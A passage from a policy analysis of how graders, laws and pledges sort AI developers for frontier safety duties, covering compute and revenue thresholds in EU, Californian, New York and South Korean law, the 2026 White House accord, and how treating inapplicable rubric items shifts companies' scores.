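The case against the existing criteria is also strong. Many of them specify a particular measure, such as watching for misuse, when the level of risk is what matters. Some indicators are so specific to hosted products that they hardly apply to open models. One such indicator in the index is whether companies publish their *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer gives its chatbot. Mistral and Z.ai could do this for their own chatbots, but anyone who runs the downloaded model writes new instructions.

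Watermarking is similar. Google's method marks a text by influencing which words the model chooses as it writes, and anyone who runs an open model can skip that step. The index credits Z.ai and DeepSeek with watermarks because Chinese rules require them, but the requirement has little effect on copies that other people run.

The larger complaint is that graders ignore what openness contributes. The ten indicators on information sharing include surveys, pledges and policy positions, but publishing a model's weights doesn't count toward the score there. Outside researchers can test an open model as much as they like and publish whatever they find without asking the developer. The index's experts found this independence lacking elsewhere, reporting that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that payment from developers and unclear rights to publish limit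 outside testing of closed models.

The index has an indicator for outside testing, but it counts only tests before release, reasonably, because only those results can change the decision to publish. Later tests are still useful. Businesses can use them to decide which models to avoid, defenders can use them to prepare, and the developer should use them to inform its next release. A fair rubric would give developers some credit for making later tests possible, and more for inviting outsiders to test a model before its weights are public.

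The benefits of open weights are also smaller than the word "open" suggests. In December 2025 the European Open Source AI Index described Mistral Large 3 as "lightweight on openness" and concluded that it set no new standard. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company a zero on disclosure of how it crawls the web for training data. Researchers who download a model can measure what it does, but without information about its training they may struggle to find out why, or to check whether the developer removed dangerous material. A company that wants credit for outside scrutiny should therefore have to publish more than the weights.

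### Replacing a criterion instead of dropping it

When a criterion stops applying after release, a grader can do something better than fail the company, pass it or drop the item. It can ask for different evidence that the same risk is under control. For example:

| Question about a closed model | Question about a model with published weights |
|---|---|
| Can the developer stop thieves from taking the weights? | Could it have kept the weights secure if the tests had gone badly? |
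| Does it detect and ban dangerous users? | Is the model still below the threshold after hostile fine-tuning? |
| Can it withdraw the model quickly? | What evidence did it require before making an irreversible decision? |
| Did independent experts test the model with its safeguards? | Did they test it without safeguards before the weights were public? |

Mistral would probably still do badly on these questions because it has published so little. But it would lose points for failing to test Large 4, not for being unable to ban users it can't see. Meta could have earned credit in 2024 for testing altered versions of Llama, which the White House study gave no credit for.

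The replacement criteria have drawbacks. Hostile fine-tuning takes money and expertise, and a developer can make its model look safe by doing it badly. Graders would have to judge how well the developer did it, which is harder than checking whether a company monitors its users. Closed developers might also object that open developers face fewer questions about security, although the questions open developers face about testing would be harder.

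## Laws and pledges that sort companies before setting duties

A government can avoid many requirements that don't apply to a company by deciding which companies a rule covers before setting their duties. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have all done this for advanced AI. Their laws sort companies mainly by training compute, whereas Wang and colleagues recommended sorting by role for pledges. The main cut-offs are 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations.

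| Law | Who owes duties on severe risks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 |
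| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies with systems trained on at least 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions | In force since January 22, 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

### The European Union's presumption

The EU AI Act sorts developers twice. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at roughly 10^23 training operations, which even a fairly modest language model exceeds.

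Under the Act, only developers of models with *systemic risk* have duties like those in the Seoul text. They must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act reserves this category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is almost the Seoul definition of frontier AI. But the Act also sets a numerical threshold, presuming that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

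The EU test is less rigid than a plain cut-off. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users.

Small companies get little relief from these duties. The Act calls for simpler ways for them to comply, but a start-up whose model has systemic risk must still assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, gives more relief to models that are relatively safe. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a model by showing that it is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. G42 included a similar comparison in its framework.

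Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties if they use a genuinely free licence. They lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk, so developers of powerful open-weight models have the same duties as developers of powerful closed ones.

### Two tiers in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law on frontier AI safety.

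The enacted text, which the archive of AI laws AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model has some basic duties:

- publish a few facts when releasing the model, such as its intended uses and a way to contact the developer
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days
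- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

A developer has many more duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it annually. The framework has to cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights, all of which also appear in the Seoul commitments. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

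SB 53 also avoids the moving baseline in some of the companies' own thresholds. The law excludes the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from something "other than a foundation model", so older chatbots don't count as sources.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version completely. Its new definition of a frontier model uses California's figure of 10^26 operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The $500 million revenue test appears in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, a weaker source.

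### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies with the most powerful systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The decree that implements the Act limits these duties to systems that meet a cut-off of 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a wide scale.

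The Act also sorts companies by how their AI is used. A company whose models are far below the cut-off still has duties if it offers AI for a high-impact field such as health care. Naver built its 2026 framework around this part of the law. It is probably more relevant to companies like Naver and Samsung, since their products are more likely to cause harm in a particular service than to help somebody build a weapon.

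### Applying the tests to six signatories

Training compute is hard to check from outside because most developers no longer publish it. Outsiders can sometimes estimate it. Training takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses and each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Zhipu has disclosed that GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters at a time and that its main training run covered 28.5 trillion tokens:

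6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations

This estimate is about a third below the EU's compute threshold, but it leaves out the later stages of training. If those stages added almost 50% more compute, GLM-5 would cross the threshold.

The table gives the most likely result for each company. The compute columns are judgements, except for Zhipu's, which rest on the estimate above.

| Signatory | Above 10^25 operations (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York, South Korea)? | Revenue above $500 million in 2025? | Public evidence on compute |
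|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost certainly | Probably | Yes | Undisclosed; GPT-6 Astra is among the most capable models |
| Amazon | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Undisclosed; signed the EU code and tested Nova Premier as a frontier model |
| Samsung | Probably not | Almost certainly not | Yes | Undisclosed; its framework covers models for phones and appliances |
| Naver | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Undisclosed; no sign of a model near the frontier |
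| Mistral | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | Undisclosed; signed the EU code, and Large 4 has about a trillion parameters |
| Zhipu | Close to the line | Probably not | Almost certainly not | GLM-5 estimate of 6.8 × 10^24, before later training |

Zhipu's revenue was about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024, so it is very unlikely to have passed $500 million in 2025. Mistral's annualised revenue was reportedly about $400 million in early 2026, so its 2025 total was almost certainly lower. Both companies are growing quickly, and Mistral could meet California's revenue test in 2027 because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

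OpenAI is the only one of the six that probably has to meet California's full duties, though Amazon may have to as well. Samsung and Naver earn far more than $500 million but probably don't train any model large enough for the law to apply. This seems a better result for Samsung than the F it probably got from The Midas Project, because Samsung doesn't have to write thresholds for models it has no plans to build.

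Mistral and Zhipu both compete with the leading labs, but California's law probably doesn't require either to publish a safety framework. If training Large 4 took more than 10^26 operations, Mistral would have to provide the basic facts and incident reports under California's law, but no thresholds. The EU's rules are more likely to cover Mistral because they apply at a lower level of compute, but they let it keep most of its framework confidential.

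### Models that need less compute

Compute is a reasonable rough guide to capability among models from the same year, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to train more efficiently. The research group Epoch AI estimated that, for language models up to 2023, the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months. If that rate held, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2026 could be matched two years later with an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^25. The later model would be just as dangerous, but it would be far below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, and only just above the EU's.

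*Distillation* creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and the small model acquires some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The first version of the RAISE Act, still available from the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That threshold was low enough to cover a serious commercial effort but not a student project. The 2026 replacement starts from California's definition instead.

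A company can also fine-tune a large model that another developer trained. Under SB 53, the compute used in the original training counts towards whether the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. But the company appears to become a *frontier developer* only if it used enough compute itself to meet the law's threshold. 01.AI, which now adapts other developers' models, would probably have no duties under the law, even if it adapted a very powerful one. That is fair for ordinary business uses, but less reassuring when the fine-tuning is harmful.

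The EU can respond by designating a model below the compute threshold. California's process is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can predict whether they will cross a compute threshold because they choose how much compute to use, but outsiders have difficulty verifying the figure unless developers disclose it. Outsiders can often test a released model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody knows the result before training.

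### What the revenue test is for

Revenue has almost nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. Samsung passes the revenue test because it sells phones and memory chips, while Zhipu fails it although its models are much closer to the frontier. The main argument for the test is that a small company may struggle to pay for a framework, annual reviews and risk assessments.

This argument is weak for companies that have already passed the compute test. A training run of 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and a company with that much money can pay for the work of writing down when it would stop. Revenue is also a poor measure of what an AI start-up can spend. Mistral raised $3.5 billion in September 2026, several times what it probably earned in 2025.

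The test sensibly counts affiliates' revenue, so a rich company cannot escape the duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

The first RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Training cost was a better measure than revenue in one way, since it shows how much the developer could spend on that particular model. But computing gets cheaper, and if prices halved, a run that had cost $120 million would cost $60 million and fall outside the law, although the model would be no safer.

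It would be fairer to use revenue to decide how much help a company gets or how long it has to comply. For example, a start-up with a frontier model could have an extra six months to set up an internal audit, but would have to publish its thresholds immediately.

### Companies just below the line

Any cut-off places different duties on some similar companies. California's duties apply to a developer that uses 1.01 × 10^26 operations but not to one that uses 0.99 × 10^26, though their models may be equally capable. A developer could stop training slightly early to stay below the threshold, although the leading companies would lose more from a weaker model than from publishing a framework.

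California's legislators acknowledged the gap in the findings at the start of SB 53. They wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this might require another law. For now, the law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models, and this encouragement doesn't extend to companies without a frontier model.

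A legislature has good reason to accept this gap, since it can penalise companies that break the law and doesn't want to burden hundreds of harmless ones. Graders impose no legal burdens, so they can cover more companies. They could ask every developer to state which of the legal thresholds its largest model has crossed. Each answer would take one sentence and reveal few commercial secrets. These answers would have settled most of the uncertain entries in the table above.

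The EU may provide some of this information anyway, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

### Sorting by dangerous skills, in secret

The American government has tried to sort models by what they can do. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".

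This solves the main problem with using compute as the test, because it includes efficient or distilled models that are good enough at hacking and excludes large but harmless ones. It covers only cyberattacks, though, so a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside it.

Secrecy is another problem. The government finalised a voluntary framework for developers of these models in August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that describes the covered models in almost the same words as the Seoul definition. Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and others at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about not being informed.

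Their complaint is reasonable. A covered developer's duties should be public, though there are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. A small company that expects to be covered next year needs to know what to prepare, and a grader can't check whether a company followed unpublished rules.

### The White House accord

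Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a public pledge at the White House on September 29, 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and 유, in the Korean report from early October, call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Most American reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the title of the document that Trump posted online. The two names almost certainly refer to the same pledge, because the date, signatories and four main points match. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

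The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies with frontier models should set up:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
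2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This is stronger on outside checks than the Seoul text, under which a company only has to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". It is also more specific about the board. But none of the four layers requires a company to publish a framework or set a threshold at which it would stop. The accord also has no penalties and, unlike the Seoul text, no deadline, so a grader checking in December 2026 could not mark Meta late for having no outside auditor.

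All six companies had already signed at Seoul, and the accord leaves out the other fourteen Seoul signatories. The shorter list is easier to grade because all six train their own models, so none can plausibly claim to have nothing the controls apply to.

The list of signatories still isn't a reliable guide to who builds the most capable models. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies develop general-purpose models and had published frameworks that The Midas Project rated as fulfilling the Seoul promise. A grader who covered only the accord's signatories would have to drop them.

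The signatories also change from one pledge to the next. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's call for AI safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December, Microsoft joined Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Google in signing ten British-backed principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Microsoft's absence from the White House accord therefore doesn't show that it avoids such promises or considers itself too far behind the frontier to make them.

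### Who writes the rules

Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the companies the accord covers, proposed it and circulated the draft, and that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang gathered support. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the text leaves room for later laws, so standards that the six companies write for themselves could come to bind others.

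South Koreans had raised this concern about a different project hours before the signing. 김 (2026), in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, provisionally named SAFA, that could start work by early 2027. It would set common methods for testing frontier models and responding to accidents. The headline describes AI safety as a private league where those who own the technology make the rules.

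South Korea's AI Safety Institute head, Kim Myung-joo, told the outlet that the country needed both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it to take part in these discussions. Building the technology will be slow and expensive. South Korea's national model project originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but officials now accept that those models have since advanced. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate frontier programme will begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Naver is not among the three developers still competing in the original project.

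The objection is partly right. Companies that write a standard can choose tests that suit their own models, or requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. An independent board committee and an outside auditor cost OpenAI very little relative to its size, but could be a real burden for a Korean start-up. If graders later adopted SAFA's standards, they would be grading companies like Naver against rules that competitors wrote.

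However, the companies with the most capable models are often the first to see a new danger, and a standards body without them would probably write worse tests. Outsiders can contribute without building such models. 김 points out that the American and British AI safety institutes already test Chinese models, and an institute in Seoul could do the same. SAFA could also publish its draft standards and let companies without frontier models comment before it adopts them.

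## How the treatment of inapplicable items changes a grade

A law can exempt a company before anyone examines what it does, but most graders start with a list of companies and a rubric, then find that some items don't apply to some companies. How they treat those items can affect a company's grade more than its conduct does.

### Four rules and an invented phone maker

Suppose a rubric has *N* indicators of equal weight. For one company, *a* of them don't apply, and the company meets *m* of the others. The grader can count the inapplicable indicators as failed, count them as met, drop them from the total, or leave the company ungraded.

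Suppose two invented companies, a phone maker and a frontier lab, are graded on a rubric with 20 indicators. Eight don't apply to the phone maker, which meets 6 of the other 12. All 20 apply to the frontier lab, which meets 12.

| Rule for inapplicable items | Formula | Phone maker | Frontier lab | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | *m* / *N* | 6/20 = 30% | 60% | Lab |
| Count as fulfilled | (*m* + *a*) / *N* | 14/20 = 70% | 60% | Phone maker |
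| Drop | *m* / (*N* − *a*) | 6/12 = 50% | 60% | Lab |
| Leave the company out | None | No score | 60% | No comparison |

The phone maker is 30 points behind, 10 behind or 10 ahead, depending only on how inapplicable items are treated. The gap between its highest and lowest scores is *a*/*N*, here 40 points, regardless of its performance.

If inapplicable items count as failed, the phone maker can score at most 60%, even if it meets all 12 indicators that apply to it. A lab that missed eight indicators would get the same score. If inapplicable items count as fulfilled, the phone maker would get 40% without meeting any of the 12, and it would need to meet only four to match the lab.

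The same reversal happens with real scores. In the figures released with *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Palantir leads Cohere by 14 passes to 13, but seven of Palantir's passes came by default, compared with four of Cohere's. Without those items, Cohere would have led by 35% (9 of 26) to 30% (7 of 23).

Dropping inapplicable items is usually the fairest of the three calculations, but it scores companies on different sets of indicators. The lab could have reached its 60% by meeting 10 of the 12 indicators that apply to both companies, which would put it far ahead of the phone maker on those, at 83% to 50%. It could also have reached 60% by meeting only five of those 12 and seven of its other eight, in which case the phone maker did better on the shared indicators. A grader who drops items should therefore publish how many remained and how the companies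 compare on the ones they share.

### How Ranking Digital Rights drops items

Graders in other fields have dealt with this problem for years. The initiative Ranking Digital Rights grades telecoms companies and internet platforms on their respect for users' privacy and freedom of expression. Its *Methods & Standards* sets out 58 indicators, most of which cover both kinds of company. The indicators on network management and government-ordered network shutdowns apply only to telecoms companies, since a search engine has no mobile network to shut down.

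Each indicator consists of several smaller questions, called elements. A company gets 100 points for an element if it fully discloses what the element covers, 50 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers exclude inapplicable elements from the score and all averages. For example, if two of an indicator's five elements don't apply and the company gets 100, 50 and 0 on the others, its score for the indicator is 50, the average of the three.

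The initiative treats a missing disclosure differently from an inapplicable element. If an element applies to a company and the researchers find no disclosure on it, the company gets 0, so it can't avoid being graded on that element by publishing nothing.

Ranking Digital Rights also adapts its questions to the type of company. Its *2019 RDR Index methodology* (2019) divides 24 companies into two groups of twelve, one for telecoms and one for internet services and phone software. Samsung was in the second group. The researchers graded its version of the Android operating system and its cloud storage service, but not its hardware. Some indicators also gained elements that applied only to phone software. So Samsung has been ranked alongside very different companies before, and was graded on services it ran.

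The World Benchmarking Alliance's *DIB 2020 Scoring guidelines* (2020), written for a benchmark on digital inclusion, similarly allow exceptions on some indicators for companies that only make hardware and for data-centre operators with no consumer products.

These precedents don't transfer perfectly to AI safety. Anyone can find out whether a company runs a mobile network or sells to consumers, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a company's best model is close to having a dangerous capability, especially if the company hasn't released it.

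### Whether the Alaga rubric adjusts for capability

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade the documents promised at Seoul before most of them existed. Their rubric has seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

- credibility: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it
- robustness: whether it allows for error and surprise
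- feasibility: whether the company can realistically do what it promises
- compliance: whether staff are likely to follow it
- empowerment: whether those staff have the resources and independence they need
- transparency: whether outsiders can understand it
- external scrutiny: whether outsiders review it and check how the company carries it out

None of the 21 indicators that spell out the criteria has a "not applicable" option, and the rubric has no formal adjustment for how capable a developer's models are.

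However, a grader could make some adjustment informally. For an A, a framework must show effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes". If that means the stakes at the company being graded, a short framework might be enough for a company with weak models. But Alaga and colleagues also describe these as the stakes of "catastrophic AI risk mitigation", which sounds more like the stakes for the whole field. On that reading, Samsung would have to show as much effort as OpenAI for an A.

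The credibility criterion is more helpful to a company with weak models because it concerns the result. A two-page framework could do well if there were good evidence that the models were harmless and that the company would notice if this changed. On robustness, Alaga and colleagues tell graders to consider that the reduction in risk may not justify extra precautions. This is close to a principle of proportionality, though they apply it to only one criterion.

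For feasibility, graders are to consider the developer's "current capabilities and constraints". Here that means its skills, staff and money, not the abilities of its models, so feasibility isn't a third adjustment. A small company could do badly on this criterion if it copied Anthropic's promises, because it couldn't carry them out, and could do well if it promised very little.

The rubric leaves proportionality to the grader's judgement, so two careful graders could give the same short framework very different grades, depending on whose stakes they had in mind. Adding a sentence to the instructions would fix this.

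### Which exercise used which rule

The table separates single items that don't fit a company from companies that the whole rubric doesn't fit. Graders often treat these two problems differently.

| Exercise | An item that doesn't fit | A company that the rubric doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker (The Midas Project) | Counted as failed, with no announced exemptions | Counted as failed |
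| SaferAI's ratings (Stelling and colleagues) | Counted as failed, unless the company strongly justifies leaving out a risk | Left out if it has no framework |
| White House study | Usually counted as fulfilled, sometimes as failed | Graded like the others |
| METR's register | No items to score | Listed without a grade, sometimes in a separate note |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Left to each expert | Left out |
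| Rubric of Alaga and colleagues | No rule | No rule |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Dropped | Graded on the questions for its type |

Only Ranking Digital Rights, which does not grade AI safety frameworks, has a stated rule of dropping inapplicable items. The White House researchers came closest when they gave a separate provenance average for companies that generate audio or images, but they kept the default passes in the totals.

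The exception in SaferAI's ratings also counts an item as fulfilled, but only if the company has earned the exemption. This avoids much of what was wrong with the default passes in the White House study.

### What companies gain under each rule

The rules also give companies different incentives. Suppose the invented phone maker launches a new product, and the eight previously inapplicable indicators now apply to it. If the company meets five of the eight, its total is 11 out of 20, or 55%, under every rule.

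| Rule before the launch | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable items count as failed | 30% | 55% |
| Inapplicable items count as fulfilled | 70% | 55% |
| Grader drops inapplicable items | 50% | 55% |

If inapplicable items count as fulfilled, the company loses 15 points for launching a product with mostly adequate safeguards. It would have kept its 70% by staying out of the market. That may be reasonable if the grade is meant to measure how much harm a company could do, but it is odd if it is meant to measure how careful the company is.

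If inapplicable items count as failed, the company gains 25 points even though its new product has brought three new failures. This rule favors companies that resemble the one the grader had in mind when writing the rubric. A company could also raise its score by writing policies for products it has no plans to make, which would take little effort and protect nobody.

Dropping the inapplicable items produces the most sensible change. The company's score rises slightly because it met 63% of the new indicators, compared with 50% of the old ones.

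Dropping inapplicable items rewards a company for persuading the grader that the items it failed don't apply. The phone maker failed six of the 12 indicators that applied to it before the launch. If it could persuade the grader that two of those six were inapplicable, it would score 6/10, or 60%, and match the lab. With three, it would score 6/9, or 67%, and beat the lab. A company that knows its own record would make this claim only about items it was going to fail.

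Counting inapplicable items as fulfilled gives companies about as strong an incentive to claim that items are inapplicable as dropping those items does, because each successful claim turns a fail into a pass worth five points. It also helps the worst companies more. A company that meets none of its applicable indicators gets 0% if the grader drops the rest, however many claims the grader accepts, but it gains five points for each accepted claim if those items count as fulfilled.

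The best argument for the uniform test in the Seoul Commitment Tracker is that counting every inapplicable item as failed gives companies no incentive to claim that an item doesn't apply to them. Leaving companies out gives them an incentive to fail the entry rule instead. SaferAI, for example, requires a published framework, so a company can avoid a grade by not publishing one. If the grader chooses companies by the strength of their models, as the Future of Life Institute does, a company can avoid a grade only by having weaker models or hiding how strong they are.

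### Who should decide that an item doesn't apply

Alaga and colleagues write that companies should not "grade their own homework", and that governments should ultimately judge whether a framework is adequate, with input from academia and civil society. The same reasoning applies to exemptions, because a company that can declare an indicator inapplicable without anyone checking controls part of its own grade.

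But the company usually knows best what its models can do, so a grader who never consults it will make mistakes. Ranking Digital Rights has a sensible compromise. Two teams of researchers assess each company, and the staff resolve any differences. The companies can then object to their initial results, but the staff change a score only if the company can point to a public document that supports the change.

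The staff also go through the indicators twice to check that they have treated all companies consistently. A similar check might have caught the inconsistency in the White House study, which exempted Palantir but not Scale AI on model weights.

The burden of proof should depend on the kind of claim. A grader can check whether a company sells an image generator by looking at its product range. But if a company claims that its model is too weak to help with a biological weapon, it should have to provide evidence, and without that evidence the grader should treat the item as applicable. A company whose models really are weak can do this cheaply by running a few public benchmarks and publishing the results. The grader can also compare the claim with the company's advertising, which would have contradicted such a claim from Inflection.

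Some companies will have good reasons not to publish their test results. Alaga and colleagues suggest audits as one way to use their rubric, because auditors can see confidential information and interview staff. An auditor could confirm that a model is far below a threshold without releasing the details. But companies might choose and pay the auditors, so graders would need to know who hired them.

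Graders should also decide which items apply to a company before they look at how well it did on them. Otherwise, a grader who likes the company may be more willing to exempt it from items it failed than from items it passed. If a claim that an item doesn't apply remains uncertain, the grader can publish the score with and without the exemption. The phone maker with three doubtful claims would score 67% with the exemptions and 50% without them, so readers would know that its position relative to the lab depended on those claims.

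### G42, Naver and Samsung across the exercises

All three companies signed the commitments at Seoul, and none was a leading developer of general-purpose models when its framework was due. Their results still range from a full pass to no score.

| Exercise | G42 | Naver | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Fulfilled | Partial | Unfulfilled |
| METR's register | Framework published | Framework published | On-device framework, in a separate note |
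| SaferAI's ratings | 24%, third of twelve | 10%, eleventh of twelve | No score |
| AI Safety Index, 2025 and 2026 | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

G42 and Naver differ mostly in what they wrote, since G42's framework has capability thresholds and Naver's 2024 framework doesn't. Two organisations with different methods put G42 ahead, which is fairly good evidence that its framework is better. The size of its lead in SaferAI's ratings is less reliable, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

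Samsung's results depend much more on the grading rules. The Midas Project, METR and SaferAI all had access to the same document. Their decisions are compatible, because everyone can agree that Samsung published something, that it wasn't about severe risks, and that this fell short of the promise. But someone who saw only one of the results would get a very different impression of Samsung depending on which one it was.

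Naver could soon have the same problem, even if its models don't change. If the same three graders assessed its 2026 framework, which deals with services instead of models, Naver might go from "partial" to "unfulfilled", from METR's main list to the separate note, and from 10% to no score.

The bottom row of the table matters most to anyone worried about actual danger. None of these exercises has examined how G42, Naver or Samsung tests and releases its models.

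### Three questions in one grade

Much of the confusion comes from using one grade to answer three questions: whether a company did what it signed up to do, whether its framework is good, and whether its conduct is adequate for the risk its models pose. Items that don't apply should be treated differently for each question.

Whether a company has kept its promise depends on how the commitment is worded. Most of the Seoul commitments are conditional on having a frontier model. A company without one hasn't broken them, just as someone who promises to return any books they borrow keeps the promise by borrowing none. A grader can reasonably count such items as fulfilled, but it is better to record that the company hasn't broken them. But the promise to publish a framework arguably covers every signatory, so a company that published neither a framework nor an explanation has failed on that item.

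The grader can assess the quality of a framework only if the signatory has one, and should usually drop the items that don't apply and grade the rest.

To grade conduct, the grader has to start with the models, whether or not the company signed the commitments, so DeepSeek and Alibaba belong in the comparison as much as Google does. It is a mistake to drop a missing safety test because the company says that its model is weak, since the test might have shown whether that is true. The entry should be "unknown" until there is evidence about the model. For a company like Samsung, fairly light evidence should be enough to change it to "low risk".

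xAI shows why the answers can differ. The Midas Project rated the company's promise as partly fulfilled, and SaferAI gave its framework 16%. Neither result captures what Stelling and colleagues report in a footnote. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them in cyberattack tests. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained those thresholds. This is important evidence about xAI's conduct, and somebody who compared only the final document with a list of criteria would miss it.

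The AI Safety Index comes closest to assessing conduct, since its experts look at test results and harms as well as policies. But its overall score is an average of its domain scores, so a company can offset poor results in one area with good ones in another.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade for this reason. They note that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise. If graders must combine the results, they suggest multiplying the weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Multiplying penalises a serious weakness more than averaging does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a product of only 0.08. However, the weights in their formula would not affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same amount. To make one category count for more,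 a grader would have to use the weights as exponents.

Multiplying the category scores would make the treatment of inapplicable items even more important. If a grader counted a whole category as failed because it didn't apply, the company's total would be zero.

A single grade has practical advantages. The White House researchers cite a 2024 study by Kogen, which found that the scores in an earlier Ranking Digital Rights index gave social movements information that was easy to understand and newsworthy. But three short verdicts would take little more room in a headline or a table. Samsung's might be "promise not kept; no framework on severe risks; risk from its models probably low but not shown", which is more useful to a reader than an F and fairer to the company.
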